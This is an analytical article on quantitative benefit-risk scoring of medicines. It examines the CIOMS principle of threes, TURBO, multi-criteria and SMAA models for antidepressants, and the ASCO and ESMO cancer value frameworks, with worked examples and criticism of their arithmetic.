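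The group wanted a standard way to reassess a drug already on sale when a serious new side effect comes to light. Between 1961 and 1994, 131 products were withdrawn from various markets for safety reasons, and outsiders rarely learned how those decisions were made. European regulators had reviewed the same data on ketorolac, a painkiller that can cause bleeding, and taken different actions. A new working group began updating the report in September 2019 (CIOMS, 2019), and the report's successor, CIOMS's *Benefit-risk balance for medicinal products*, appeared in 2025.

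### The principle of threes

Edwards, Wiholm and Martinez (1996), in *Concepts in risk-benefit assessment*, proposed judging a medicine by the seriousness, duration and incidence of the disease, of the improvement the drug brings, and of its adverse effects. (This Edwards is not the inventor of SMART.) CIOMS turned the idea into a scored grid.

| Property | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
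| Seriousness | Fatal | Disabling | Inconvenient |
| Duration | Permanent | Persistent | Temporary |
| Incidence | Common | Infrequent | Rare |

No effect scores 0. The assessor adds the three scores, without weights, for each of the disease, the drug's effect on it and the worst adverse reaction, then compares the totals. CIOMS tried the grid on real cases, including these three. Each sum lists the scores for seriousness, duration and incidence, in that order.

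| Drug and use | Disease | Drug's effect | Main adverse reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felbamate, for Lennox-Gastaut syndrome (a severe epilepsy) | 3+3+1 = 7 | 3+3+0 = 6 | Aplastic anaemia (bone marrow failure): 3+3+2 = 8 |
| Dipyrone, for mild pain | 1+1+3 = 5 | 3+3+0 = 6 | Agranulocytosis (loss of infection-fighting white cells): 3+2+1 = 6 |
| Aspirin, for mild pain | 1+1+3 = 5 | 3+3+0 = 6 | Stomach or bowel bleeding: 3+2+2 = 7 |

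All three drugs score 6 for effect, although two of them relieve mild pain and felbamate greatly reduces illness and deaths from an epilepsy that no other drug controls. In the grid, the effect score depends on how much of the disease the drug removes, and the seriousness of the disease has a separate column, so complete relief of a headache scores as high as rescue from a fatal illness. Subtracting the reaction total from the effect total gives 0 for dipyrone and −2 for felbamate.

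CIOMS nevertheless concluded, for reasons not included in the grid, that doctors could use felbamate for this syndrome, though not for epilepsy in general. The drug kills roughly 1 in 6,000 patients who take it, about 1 in 500 untreated patients die of the disease, and surgery, the only alternative, is about as risky as the drug. The disease is therefore about twelve times as deadly as the treatment, but the grid gives the treatment's main reaction 8 points and the disease 7.

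The incidence row causes this reversal. In that row, CIOMS scored the disease by how common it is in the population, so 400 cases a year in France earned 1 point. It scored the reaction by how common it is among treated patients, so 1 in 4,000 earned 2. But everyone who takes the drug already has the disease, so for them its incidence is 100%. The row also limits the benefit score, because a drug that treats a disease without preventing it gets 0 for incidence. Its effect can't exceed 6 points, while a reaction can reach 9.

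A one-point change can also alter the conclusion. The CIOMS text gives the duration of aplastic anaemia 2 points, but the grid has 3. With 2, the reaction and disease totals are equal, so the reaction no longer scores as marginally worse. CIOMS warned that small changes on a range of 0 to 3 could give quite different results, and recognised that some assessors would give the reaction's incidence 3 points instead of 2.

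A one-point difference on the grid can correspond to a large difference in deaths. Dipyrone scores 6 and aspirin 7, both overall and among people over 60. Counting deaths from agranulocytosis, aplastic anaemia, severe allergic reactions and bleeding, CIOMS estimated 0.11 excess deaths per million short-term users a week for dipyrone and 1.66 for aspirin, a fifteenfold difference. Among people over 60, the difference was almost thirtyfold (0.33 against 9.51).

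Because the scores are averaged, a second reaction can even make a drug look safer. For quinine, once a common treatment for leg cramps, CIOMS scored two reactions, a shortage of blood platelets at 5 points and a disturbed heart rhythm at 3, for a mean of 4. With the platelet problem alone, quinine would have scored 5.

CIOMS also tried a version that multiplies instead of adding. Low, medium and high now score 10, 20 and 30, and the benefit is the cure rate times seriousness times duration. In its example, an antibiotic cures 40% of flare-ups of chronic bronchitis, so the benefit is 0.4 × 30 × 20 = 240. The group scored the seriousness of bronchitis as 30 because the disease is disabling, but its own table puts disabling diseases in the middle band, which would make the benefit 160. CIOMS scores each adverse reaction the same way. A rash in 20% of patients scores 0.2 × 10 × 10 = 20, and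 fatal agranulocytosis in 0.0005% scores 0.000005 × 30 × 30 = 0.0045.

Multiplying by the probability is sounder than adding a point for it, because expected harm is probability times severity, but the severity scores are a problem. One death contributes 30 × 30 = 900 and one rash 10 × 10 = 100, so a death counts the same as nine rashes that clear up within about three days. CIOMS then averaged the reactions, first within the common and the rare groups and then across the two, and divided the benefit by the result to get a ratio of 35.9. Summing the harms, as an additive model would, gives a ratio of 6.0. Later in the chapter, the group advises against using the expression "benefit-risk ratio" until someone has validated a way of calculating one.

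In its 2010 review of methods, the European Medicines Agency compared the grid to the tables in consumer magazines that rate products feature by feature. It found such displays useful, but judged the principle of threes too simplistic for even moderately complex cases and objected that unweighted totals treat all attributes as equally important. *Principle of Threes*, published two years later by PROTECT, a European research consortium on drug safety, calls the scoring crude, notes that it ignores statistical uncertainty and people's preferences, and recommends it at most for quick initial assessments.

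### TURBO

The second scheme in CIOMS IV is TURBO, the Transparent Uniform Risk/Benefit Overview, by Willem Amery of the Janssen Research Foundation. It leaves out the disease as a separate column and gives each drug two numbers:

benefit factor = main benefit (1 to 5) + ancillary benefit (0 to 2)

risk factor = worst adverse effect (1 to 5) + second adverse effect (0 to 2)

The score for an adverse effect comes from a grid of severity against frequency, each with five levels. Severity runs from some hindrance (1), through temporarily incapacitating (2), incapacitating (3) and life-shortening (4), to life-threatening (5). Amery wanted assessors to judge each risk assuming proper management, so a bleeding risk that monitoring can prevent counts for less. The score for the main benefit comes from a similar grid, whose top severity level is a condition that the drug makes less immediately life-threatening.

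The smaller scores follow fixed rules, which Amery described as tentative. The assessor scores the second adverse effect on the same grid. A score of 5 adds 2 to the risk factor, a score of 4 adds 1, and lower scores add nothing. A useful extra medical effect, such as lower cholesterol from a diabetes drug, adds 2 to the benefit factor, and a practical advantage such as once-daily dosing adds 1.

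Suppose the diabetes drug scores 3 for its main benefit. Adding the cholesterol effect brings its benefit factor to 5. If its two worst adverse effects both score 4, its risk factor is 4 + 1 = 5. The assessor plots the drug on a chart, with benefit along the bottom and risk up the side. The best drugs lie at the bottom right and the worst at the top left, and drugs in between need closer judgment. Rival drugs can share a chart, and a drug with two uses gets two points on it, because its benefit differs between them.

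The European Medicines Agency's review describes TURBO as a weighted average of each pair of scores. CIOMS's version adds the two scores, and the weighting comes from their ranges, which are four points for the main score and two for the extra score. This allows some odd trade-offs. Once-daily dosing counts as much as a whole step in the main benefit. A drug with two adverse effects that each score 4 gets a risk factor of 5, while a drug with one scoring 4 and six scoring 3 gets a risk factor of 4.

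The agency objected to this narrowing because two benefits and two risks would usually not be enough for a regulator. It accepted that a smaller multi-criteria analysis would often give the same answer as a large one, since only a few attributes end up affecting the result, but nobody can tell at the start which ones. It concluded that TURBO was transparent but too simple for regulatory decisions, and that it lacked the theoretical basis of full MCDA.

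### Eli Lilly's model

The third scheme starts from that theory. James Felli, Rebecca Noel and Patrizia Cavazzoni, of the drug company Eli Lilly, described it in *A Multiattribute Model for Evaluating the Benefit-Risk Profiles of Treatment Alternatives* (2009). They observed that evidence on a medicine comes in very different forms, from randomised trials to studies of long-term health and doctors' reports of suspected side effects. The literature offered little guidance on how to weigh it all. They thought a plain list of benefits and risks was useful, but expected more from a systematic process that others could follow.

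Their model applies MCDA to several benefits and risks, and puts each attribute on a categorical value scale. This resembles the principle of threes, but CIOMS numbered its bands 1, 2 and 3 for convenience, whereas the numbers on a value scale have to reflect how much better people judge one band to be than the next.

The model combines measured data with such judgments, which can come from different people, such as a physician and a patient. Two people who disagree about a drug can then see whether they disagree about the facts or about how much weight to give them. The model compares treatment alternatives only within a defined context. It does not give a drug a single score for all purposes, because the drug may do well against one rival in one group of patients and badly elsewhere.

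Felli and colleagues meant the model to give scientists, physicians, regulators and companies a common way to discuss trade-offs, both before a drug goes on sale and afterwards. The history of the painkiller dipyrone shows why this is needed. Regulators in the United States and Sweden took dipyrone off the market after reports of fatal agranulocytosis. Later research compared deaths from agranulocytosis with deaths from other reactions and other painkillers. The company, Hoechst, applied again, and Sweden reapproved the drug in 1995. A shared list of attributes would have led regulators to consider total deaths from the start, as well as the one adverse reaction that led to the withdrawal.

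The European Medicines Agency cited the Lilly model as a recent example of how MCDA lets people compare benefits with risks, and it rated MCDA much more favourably than the two CIOMS schemes. It judged the method logical and coherent, and a strong candidate for testing in real regulatory work. Its one reservation was that recent applications in the medical literature had ignored MCDA's ability to handle uncertainty. The agency went on to test full models itself, and later saw them as most useful for difficult or contentious cases.

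### Simulating the results and the weights

Tervonen, Hillege and colleagues (2010), in *A state-of-the-art multi-criteria model for drug benefit-risk analysis*, turned that reservation into a direct criticism of the Lilly model. They accepted that categories make a model easier to apply in different contexts, but saw a substantial risk of losing information when an analyst sorts continuous measurements into a few categories. They also objected that Felli and colleagues ignored sampling error by using only point estimates (the single best figure for each result). In the Lilly model, a side-effect rate of 12% therefore counts the same whether it comes from fifty patients or five thousand.

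Their alternative is stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which uses the additive model with straight-line value functions but doesn't need exact results or exact weights. A computer first draws a plausible result for each drug on each attribute. In their example, the rate of diarrhoea on the antidepressant fluoxetine was 11.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.8% to 16.6%, so the computer draws from a normal curve with a mean of 11.7 and a standard deviation of (16.6 − 6.8)/(2 × 1.96) = 2.5. It then draws a set of weights at random, with every set that adds up to 1 equally likely, totals the scores and ranks the drugs. It runs this whole process 10,000 times, which makes the resulting percentages accurate to about one percentage point.

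These runs produce three outputs. The rank acceptability index is the share of runs in which a drug takes a given rank. The central weights are the average of the weights in the runs that the drug won, and represent the preferences of a typical person who would choose it. The confidence factor is the drug's chance of finishing first if the decision-maker holds exactly those central weights, so it reflects only the uncertainty in the clinical data.

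Tervonen and colleagues took their data from a published meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) of newer antidepressants. Response means an improvement of at least half on a standard depression scale, and the table gives each drug's response rate as a multiple of fluoxetine's. For side effects, it gives the percentage of patients who had each one.

| Drug | Response | Diarrhoea | Dizziness | Headache | Insomnia | Nausea |
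|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine | 1.00 | 11.7 | 7.2 | 16.6 | 13.7 | 18.6 |
| Paroxetine | 1.09 | 9.2 | 10.6 | 21.2 | 14.3 | 18.3 |
| Sertraline | 1.10 | 15.4 | 7.5 | 20.2 | 15.0 | 19.5 |
| Venlafaxine | 1.12 | 5.5 | 15.7 | 12.8 | 11.2 | 31.0 |

They ran the analysis first without any preferences and then with the help of an expert on antidepressants. She only had to rank the attributes by their swings, not give them weights. For mild depression she put diarrhoea first, followed by nausea, dizziness, insomnia, headache and finally response. For severe depression she moved response to the top and kept the rest in the same order. The computer then drew only weights that fitted her ranking.

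| Share of runs in which the drug ranks first | No preferences | Mild depression | Severe depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine | 20% | 30% | 1% |
| Paroxetine | 25% | 45% | 42% |
| Sertraline | 17% | 4% | 18% |
| Venlafaxine | 39% | 21% | 40% |

For severe depression, paroxetine and venlafaxine are nearly tied. Paroxetine is the steadier choice because it leads in both scenarios and rarely comes last (5% of runs for mild depression and 7% for severe). Fluoxetine is a reasonable choice for mild depression, but it comes last in 71% of runs for severe depression. Tervonen and colleagues suggest that a doctor who must still prescribe such a low-ranked drug, perhaps because of an allergy or a reimbursement rule, should be ready to switch to another.

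The central weights describe the typical preferences of someone who would favour each drug. The typical supporter of fluoxetine gives response a weight of 0.08 and dizziness 0.23, while the typical supporter of venlafaxine gives response 0.18 and nausea 0.09. The confidence factor is the probability that a drug is the best choice for someone with its central weights. It is 0.74 for venlafaxine, 0.48 for fluoxetine, 0.45 for paroxetine and 0.34 for sertraline. A person whose weights match fluoxetine's therefore has about an even chance that another drug is better, and Tervonen and colleagues considered the data too uncertain for that person to make a truly informed choice.

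The run without preferences still gives side effects more weight than response. When all sets of weights are equally likely, each of the six attributes gets an average weight of one sixth. Five of the attributes are side effects, so their combined average weight is five times that of response, the attribute for whether the drug works. Adding a sixth side effect would lower the average weight of response to one seventh.

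The ranges are also a problem. Tervonen and colleagues set them by the outer ends of the drugs' confidence intervals, which makes them local scales in Monat's sense. The dizziness range extends to 24.4% only because venlafaxine's rate is high and uncertain. Without venlafaxine, the range would be 4.4% to about 13.7%, and each percentage point of dizziness would count more than twice as much. The European Medicines Agency considers a method sound only if, among other things, adding or removing an option doesn't change how the others compare. A method that takes its ranges from the data can fail this test.

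### What categories lose, and what they allow

The same data show how much information a categorical scale might have lost. For severe depression, the expert's ranking gives rank-order centroid weights of 0.41 for response, 0.24 for diarrhoea, 0.16 for nausea and smaller weights for the rest. With these weights and the average results, paroxetine and venlafaxine both score 0.54, sertraline 0.48 and fluoxetine 0.38.

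If a designer divides each range into five equal bands and gives every result its band's middle value, paroxetine still scores 0.54, but venlafaxine drops to 0.49, behind sertraline at 0.51. Much of the change comes from response, where all three drugs fall in the same band, so venlafaxine loses its small advantage. The gap between venlafaxine and sertraline changes by 0.08, which is well below the worst-case error of 0.2 for five equal bands but enough to move venlafaxine from joint first to third.

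In return, a designer has to define the categories only once. The antidepressant model can't be used for painkillers, because each new group of drugs needs its own attributes and ranges, a new meta-analysis and another session with an expert. Tervonen and colleagues considered a more general model built on the broad health questions in standard quality-of-life questionnaires, but feared that it would miss differences between similar drugs. With fixed categories, a regulator can put this year's drug on the scale used for last year's and ask why two similar results fell into different bands. Fixed categories are closer to the common platform Felli and colleagues wanted than a simulation that is rebuilt for each group of drugs.

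SMAA is easier to reuse across people, because the data stay the same and each doctor, patient or regulator supplies a new ranking of the attributes. Mt-Isa, Wang and colleagues (2012) noted this potential in *Review of methodologies for benefit and risk assessment of medication*, written for the PROTECT consortium. They recommended 13 of 47 approaches for further testing, including standard MCDA and SMAA but not the principle of threes or TURBO. They thought SMAA's complexity might be the main barrier to its use in real medical decisions.

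The two objections to the Lilly model also have different remedies. Only finer bands or continuous curves can recover the information that categories lose. To account for sampling error, a computer can sort each simulated result into the existing bands and count how often each drug comes out ahead.

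## The American cancer score that dropped its benefit bands and kept its toxicity bands

The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), a professional society for cancer doctors, publishes the Net Health Benefit score, which compares a cancer treatment with the control treatment in a single randomised trial. In the first version, published in June 2015, the reader sorted the gain in survival into one of five bands. A year later ASCO replaced those bands with a continuous formula, but it still sorts side effects into bands. The score does not include cost, but ASCO's form showed the drug's monthly price beside it for doctor and patient to weigh together.

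### Five bands and a multiplier

Under the 2015 rules, summarised in The ASCO Post's *ASCO Statement*, a treatment earned 1 to 5 points according to its benefit band, and a multiplier converted those points into a clinical benefit score.

| Type of treatment | Result | Band points | Multiplier | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced cancer | Median overall survival | 1 to 5 | 16 | 80 |
| Advanced cancer | Median progression-free survival | 1 to 5 | 11 | 55 |
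| Advanced cancer | Response rate | 1 to 5 | 8 | 40 |
| Intended to cure | Hazard ratio for death | 1 to 5 | 16 | 80 |
| Intended to cure | Hazard ratio for disease-free survival | 1 to 5 | 15 | 75 |

The reader used only one row, choosing overall survival if the trial had reported it and another result only if it had not. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, and disease-free survival is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. For advanced cancer, the band depended on the percentage gain over the control group.

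Toxicity then added or subtracted up to 20 points. In advanced cancer, a treatment could also earn 10 points for relieving symptoms and up to 20 for extending patients' time off treatment. The maximum score was therefore 130 for advanced cancer and 100 for treatment intended to cure.

Healio's *ASCO creates framework to measure value of cancer treatment* (2015) reported some of the first scores. Adding bevacizumab to chemotherapy for advanced lung cancer raised median survival from 10.3 to 12.3 months. This 19% gain fell in the lowest band, and the treatment scored 16 out of 130. Each higher band added another 16 points, while the largest possible deduction for toxicity was 20. A few extra days of median survival could therefore outweigh a large difference in side effects if they moved a treatment into the next band.

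### The comments that led to the change

ASCO received more than 400 comments on the 2015 version. Many of the written objections came from industry, which had an interest in higher scores, but several were about arithmetic and are easy to check.

The National Pharmaceutical Council's *NPC Comments on ASCO Framework* (2015) pointed out that, under the toxicity bands, a drug that caused severe side effects 49% more often than its rival got the same toxicity score, zero, as one that caused them 49% less often. If 40% of patients on the control treatment had severe side effects, a new drug could raise that share to 59% or cut it to 21% without gaining or losing a point. The council, which drug companies support, also noted that scores bunched below 50.

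Another objection was that a median doesn't show whether some patients live much longer than the rest. The council described a drug that adds only a month or two to median survival but leaves 12% of patients alive at five years, against 4% on the comparator. BIO (2015), the trade association for biotechnology companies, gave a similar example in which 10% of patients were alive after two years, against 2% on the comparator.

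Both groups called the multipliers of 16, 11 and 8 arbitrary, and so did Friends of Cancer Research's *Friends Comment Letter Regarding ASCO Value Framework*. Its example was crizotinib, a lung cancer drug that first won approval because tumours shrank in 50% to 60% of patients. That response rate earned 24 points (3 band points times 8). Health economists gave the most useful advice on the weights. In *ISPOR Comments on ASCO Value Framework*, Malone, Berg and colleagues (2016) urged ASCO to have specialists in multi-criteria decision analysis validate and revise them.

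ASCO kept the additive structure but changed how it measured benefit. *ASCO Releases the Updated Version of Its Value Framework*, an ASCO Post article in which task force chair Lowell Schnipper discusses the revision, says the main reason was to reflect the true differences between treatments more accurately. According to Oncology Business News' *ASCO Says Its Revised Value Model Is More Practical* (2016), ASCO considered the hazard ratio a more complete measure than the survival figures it replaced. A comparison of medians depends on where the two survival curves cross the 50% line, while a hazard ratio uses every death in the trial.

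ASCO's FAQ describes the change as a move away from absolute improvements in survival. That is misleading, because the 2015 bands already used percentage gains. Both versions leave out how many months a patient gains.

### From hazard ratio to points

The current rules for advanced cancer are in ASCO's 2020 *Value Framework Net Health Benefit Worksheet*. The reader goes down a list of results and stops at the first one that the trial reports and that is statistically significant.

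| Result | Clinical benefit score |
|---|---|
| Hazard ratio for death | 100 × (1 − hazard ratio) |
| Median overall survival | 100 × gain ÷ control median |
| Hazard ratio for progression or death | 80 × (1 − hazard ratio) |
| Median progression-free survival | 80 × gain ÷ control median |

The 2016 form also scored trials that reported only a response rate, by multiplying that rate by 70. Crizotinib would have earned 35 to 42 points that way. The worksheet omits this step because such trials often have no control group, which the toxicity score requires.

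The formula removes the jumps between bands, so a hazard ratio of 0.80 earns 20 points and one of 0.79 earns 21. In 2015 a step in progression-free survival counted for 69% as much as a step in overall survival, and it now counts for 80%. For response rate the figure rose from 50% to 70%. When critics called the score arbitrary, ASCO answered that overall survival should count most and response rate least. That answer justifies the order of the three measures but not how far apart their weights should be.

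The score also still has a cut-point at statistical significance. Suppose a drug has a hazard ratio of 0.85 for death and 0.50 for progression. If the trial is too small for the survival result to be significant, the drug scores 80 × 0.50 = 40. If a larger trial finds the same ratios and the survival result is significant, the score drops to 15, even though the evidence that the drug prolongs life is stronger.

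The formulas for hazard ratios and medians also give different scores for the same benefit. In the worksheet's example, a rise in the median from 6.3 to 8.1 months earns 28.6 points. If patients in each group die at a constant rate, the hazard ratio for the same trial is 6.3/8.1 = 0.78, which earns 22. Under the same assumption, a drug that doubles median survival earns 100 points with the median formula and 50 with the hazard ratio formula. ASCO uses the hazard ratio when it is available, so the difference matters only for trials that report only medians.

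A single number also doesn't show how uncertain the result is. The invented cancer drug has a hazard ratio of 0.75 and scores 25 points, but the ends of its confidence interval would score 1 and 43. The score doesn't depend on how long patients live without the drug, so a ratio of 0.75 scores 25 whether the drug adds a month of life or a year.

ASCO's task force recognised this and wrote that the doctor has to explain the absolute gain, in weeks or months, when discussing the score. Waldeck, Botteman and colleagues (2017), in *The Importance of Economic Perspective and Quantitative Approaches in Oncology Value Frameworks*, go further and recommend that a tool for individual patients use only absolute measures. They argue that hazard ratios are hard to explain correctly to a layperson and that relative measures tend to make a benefit look larger than it is. Their case is strong for ASCO's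 score, which was designed for conversations with patients, but a statistician comparing many trials has more reason to prefer hazard ratios.

### The toxicity points

Cancer trials grade side effects from 1 (mild) to 5 (fatal). The 2015 version counted only grades 3 to 5. Patients told ASCO that even mild effects can spoil daily life, so the revised version counts grades 1 and 2 as well. Schnipper said that the task force didn't feel it should judge which side effects matter to patients. Each side effect in each group earns points according to its grade and frequency:

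| Grade | Less frequent | More frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | under 10% of patients: 0.5 | 10% or more: 1 |
| 3 or 4 | under 5% of patients: 1.5 | 5% or more: 2 |

The same side effect can earn points in both rows. Diarrhoea that is mild in half of the patients and severe in a fifth earns 1 + 2 = 3. A side effect that nobody has earns nothing, and abnormal laboratory results don't count unless the patient notices something. The points for each group are then added up, and the toxicity score is:

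20 × (1 − total for the new treatment ÷ total for the control)

If symptoms from the new treatment persist a year after it ends, and none persist in the control group, the reader subtracts 5 more. The result must stay between −20 and 20. Fatal side effects have no row in the revised table, so they affect the score only as deaths in the survival results.

### The bonus points

A treatment for advanced cancer can earn four bonuses:

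- 20 points for the "tail of the curve", if at twice the control group's median survival more than 20% of the control patients are alive and the share alive on the new treatment is at least 1.5 times as large. The bonus is 16 points if the trial has only progression-free survival.
- 10 points for a statistically significant improvement in any cancer symptom.
- 10 points for a statistically significant improvement in quality of life, even on one part of a questionnaire.
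- 20 times the percentage improvement in time off treatment, so that a 20% improvement earns 4 points.

*Measuring the Value of New Drugs* (2017) puts the highest possible score, with all the bonuses, at about 180. For treatments intended to cure, ASCO's separate *Value Framework Net Health Benefit Worksheet* counts disease-free survival in full and offers only the tail bonus. Its instructions for that bonus are reversed, so following them literally would reward a treatment when the control group did better.

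ASCO added the tail bonus in response to the complaint about long-term survivors, but it doesn't help the drug in the council's example. If control patients die at a constant rate and 4% are alive at five years, their median survival is about 13 months. The worksheet compares the curves at twice that, 26 months, so the drug's advantage at five years isn't counted. A drug that adds a month or two to the median is unlikely to have 1.5 times as many patients alive at 26 months as the control.

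Drugs whose survival curves have no unusual tail can also earn the bonus. With constant death rates, a quarter of control patients are alive at twice their median survival time, so the new treatment needs 37.5% alive at that point. This requires a hazard ratio of 0.7075 or less. A ratio of 0.71 falls just short and scores 29, while a ratio of 0.70 scores 30 + 20 = 50. ASCO removed 16-point jumps from the benefit score but added a 20-point jump for survival that the hazard ratio had already counted.

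### The aflibercept example

The worksheet for advanced cancer uses a trial of aflibercept as its example. The patients all had colorectal cancer that had spread after earlier chemotherapy, and they received a standard three-drug combination with either aflibercept or a placebo. The hazard ratio for death was 0.817 (confidence interval 0.713 to 0.937), so the clinical benefit score is 100 × (1 − 0.817) = 18.3.

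The trial report gave side effects of any grade, of grade 3 and of grade 4, so ASCO had to work out the milder ones by subtraction. Diarrhoea affected 69.2% of aflibercept patients, 19.0% at grade 3 and 0.3% at grade 4. That leaves 49.9% with grade 1 or 2. Doing the same for every side effect gives these counts:

| Grade and frequency | Points each | Aflibercept | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 or 2, 10% or more | 1 | 15 | 12 |
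| Grade 1 or 2, under 10% | 0.5 | 6 | 10 |
| Grade 3 or 4, 5% or more | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Grade 3 or 4, under 5% | 1.5 | 13 | 14 |
| Total points | | 51.5 | 46 |

The ratio is 51.5/46 = 1.12, so the toxicity score is 20 × (1 − 1.12) = −2.4, and the two scores add up to 15.9. Aflibercept gets no bonuses. The rule requires more than 20% of the control group to be alive at twice that group's median, and about 19% of the placebo group was, compared with 27% of the aflibercept group. ASCO reports a final score of 16.

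The worksheet lists 16 common milder side effects for aflibercept but enters 15 as the first count. The correct count of 16 gives a total of 52.5, a toxicity score of −2.8 and a final score of 15.47, which rounds to 15.5 at one decimal place and to 15 as a whole number.

The error makes little difference to aflibercept, but it shows how easily a careful reader can make a mistake when counting more than eighty entries. The list also has separate entries for haemorrhage and nosebleeds. The haemorrhage entry probably already includes nosebleeds, which are a kind of haemorrhage. If it does, dropping the separate nosebleed entry brings the score back up to 16.

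### What the toxicity score misses

The corrected count gives aflibercept 6.5 more toxicity points than placebo. Seven side effects, including mild headache and severe high blood pressure, had rates above a cut-point on aflibercept and below it on placebo, which adds 3.5 points. The other 3 points come from severe nosebleeds and severe hoarseness, which occurred in under 5% of aflibercept patients and in nobody on placebo. One aflibercept patient with each would have added the same 3 points.

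Severe diarrhoea adds nothing to the difference. It affected 19.3% of patients on aflibercept and at least 5% on placebo, so it scores 2 points in both groups. A severe effect scores the same 2 points whether it occurs in 6% of patients or 60%, and a single case already scores 1.5. A severe effect in one patient out of 500 also counts for more than a milder one in 90% of patients.

The invented cancer drug raises the rate of severe infections from 5% to 12.5% and of lasting nerve damage from 10% to 30%. All four figures are in the upper band for their grade, so the two groups have equal totals and the toxicity score is zero. If some patients in both groups still have nerve damage after a year, the extra deduction doesn't apply either. The drug then scores 25, the same as if it had no side effects beyond those of standard care.

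Dividing one total by the other also makes the score depend on side effects that are equally common in both groups. If a new drug has 20 points and the control has 10, the toxicity score is −20. Recording ten more points of such side effects in each group raises the totals to 30 and 20 and improves the score to −10, although the difference between the treatments hasn't changed.

Side effects that earn the same points in both groups greatly reduce aflibercept's toxicity penalty. They account for 39.5 of its 52.5 points. Without them, aflibercept has 13 points, twice placebo's 6.5, so its toxicity score goes from −2.8 to −20 and its Net Health Benefit falls from 15.5 to −1.7. Neither Net Health Benefit figure is the correct one. The penalty depends heavily on how many shared side effects the investigators chose to list, which varies between trial reports.

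The ratio also breaks the independence condition for an additive model. One more common severe side effect lowers the score by 0.9 points if the control group's toxicity total is 46, and by 4 points if it is 10. The survival gain needed to offset it therefore depends on how many other side effects the control treatment has. Scoring each side effect by the difference between the groups' percentages, weighted by severity, would avoid this and remove the need for bands.

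Gains and losses are unequal too. A drug with twice the control's toxicity total loses 20 points, but a drug with half the total gains only 10. A drug would have to cause no side effects to gain 20.

### How people use the score now

ASCO intended the score for use in the consulting room. It planned software that would let each patient change the weight of benefit against toxicity, and Schnipper gave the example of a flute player who doesn't want numb fingers. But a single weight for toxicity would help that patient little. If the control group has 46 points, numbness that is common at both grades takes about 1.3 points off the new drug's score. Doubling the weight on toxicity raises this to 2.6 points, but it also doubles the penalty for every other side effect.

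Schrag (2017), an oncologist who had worked on the framework, said in the talk *Oncology Value Frameworks* that such tools were not yet practical for clinical decisions. She reported that in November 2016 ASCO had moved its emphasis from the bedside towards treatment guidelines and pathways, which are standard plans of care.

Her examples show how hard the form is to apply. She gave 43 points to adding temozolomide to radiotherapy for glioblastoma, a brain cancer: 33 for a hazard ratio of 0.67 and 10 for the tail of the curve. The rules in the same talk allow either 20 tail points for overall survival or none, so the total should have been 53 or 33. *Value-Based Care in Systemic Therapy* reports that different clinicians get different scores for the same treatment, and *Anticancer drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration for gastrointestinal malignancies* attributes the score's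 limited uptake to the cumbersome toxicity step.

ASCO still presents the 2016 version, with the later worksheets, as its framework, and describes it mainly as an aid to shared decisions between doctors and patients. Researchers also use it for other purposes. Yoon, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of changes in the clinical benefits of oncology drugs over time*, scored drugs that South Korea's health insurance pays for, to see whether later publications changed the drugs' assessed benefit. *Characteristics of indications, clinical trial evidence, clinical benefits and the costs* used it to study negotiated drug prices in China. Such studies often apply the European cancer scale to the same trials.

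These studies compare scores from different trials, which ASCO warned against because the patients and control treatments differ. They also need a definition of a worthwhile benefit, and ASCO never set one, as *Clinical benefit of immune checkpoint inhibitors* notes. *Association between control group therapy and magnitude of clinical benefit* follows earlier work in counting 45 points or more as substantial, which turns the continuous score back into two bands. With equal toxicity and no bonuses, a drug needs a hazard ratio for death of 0.55 to reach 45 points, but if death rates are constant, 0.70 is enough because the drug also earns the tail bonus.

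## The European cancer scale, and how far it agrees with the American one

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), a professional society for cancer doctors, published its Magnitude of Clinical Benefit Scale in 2015, the same year ASCO published its scale. Treatments intended to cure get a grade of A, B or C, and all others get a number from 5 down to 1. ESMO counts A, B, 5 and 4 as substantial benefit. Price does not affect the grade. ESMO revised the scale in 2017 and 2025 and kept the bands both times.

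The evidence is usually a single randomised trial with a positive result, meaning either a statistically significant improvement or a finding that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin (non-inferiority). For solid tumours, the reader picks one of six forms according to the type of trial.

| Aim of treatment | Evidence | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Cure | Randomised trial | A to C |
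| Cure | Trial of a reduced treatment, without a control group | A to C |
| Longer or better life | Randomised trial, overall survival | 1 to 5 |
| Longer or better life | Randomised trial, progression-free survival | 1 to 4 |
| Longer or better life | Randomised trial, response rate, quality of life or non-inferiority | 1 to 4 |
| Longer or better life | Trial without a control group, in a rare disease or one with few treatments | 1 to 4 |

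*ESMO-Magnitude of Clinical Benefit Scale for Haematological Malignancies* (Kiesewetter, Macintyre and Cherny, 2023) adapted the scale to blood cancers. On the adapted version's form for curative trials, a survival improvement of at least 5% earns an A and one of less than 3% earns a C, according to MDedge's *ESMO helps hematologists assess new cancer drugs*.

The step from 3 to 4 has the most practical consequences. Since 2019 the World Health Organization has used the scale to screen cancer drugs for its Essential Medicines List, a model list of the medicines that health systems need most. A drug should generally have a grade of A, B, 4 or 5 before it gets a full evaluation. ESMO also prints the grades in its treatment guidelines. In 2024 it surveyed 73 national cancer societies. Of the 51 that replied, 16 said the scale supports healthcare decisions in their country. Austria and Israel,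 for example, use a high grade as one criterion for deciding which drugs to cover.

### The survival form, step by step

The cut-points for survival depend on how long patients live on the control treatment. The 2025 instructions have separate sheets for control medians under 12 months, from 12 to under 24, from 24 to under 36, and from 36 months upwards. ESMO's *Evaluation Form 2A* for blood cancers uses these bands when the control median is under 12 months:

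| Preliminary grade | Hazard ratio for death | Gain in median survival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.65 or less | 3 months or more |
| 3 | 0.65 or less | 2 to under 3 months |
| 2 | 0.65 or less | 1.5 to under 2 months |
| 2 | above 0.65, up to 0.70 | 1.5 months or more |
| 1 | above 0.70 | any |
| 1 | any | under 1.5 months |

ESMO had the same bands on its 2017 form for solid tumours.

The reader first compares the lower end of the hazard ratio's 95% confidence interval, not the estimate itself, with the cut-point, and then checks the gain in median survival in months. Both conditions have to hold, so no hazard ratio can make up for a gain of less than 1.5 months. In the additive model, by contrast, a large enough benefit on one attribute can make up for a poor result on another.

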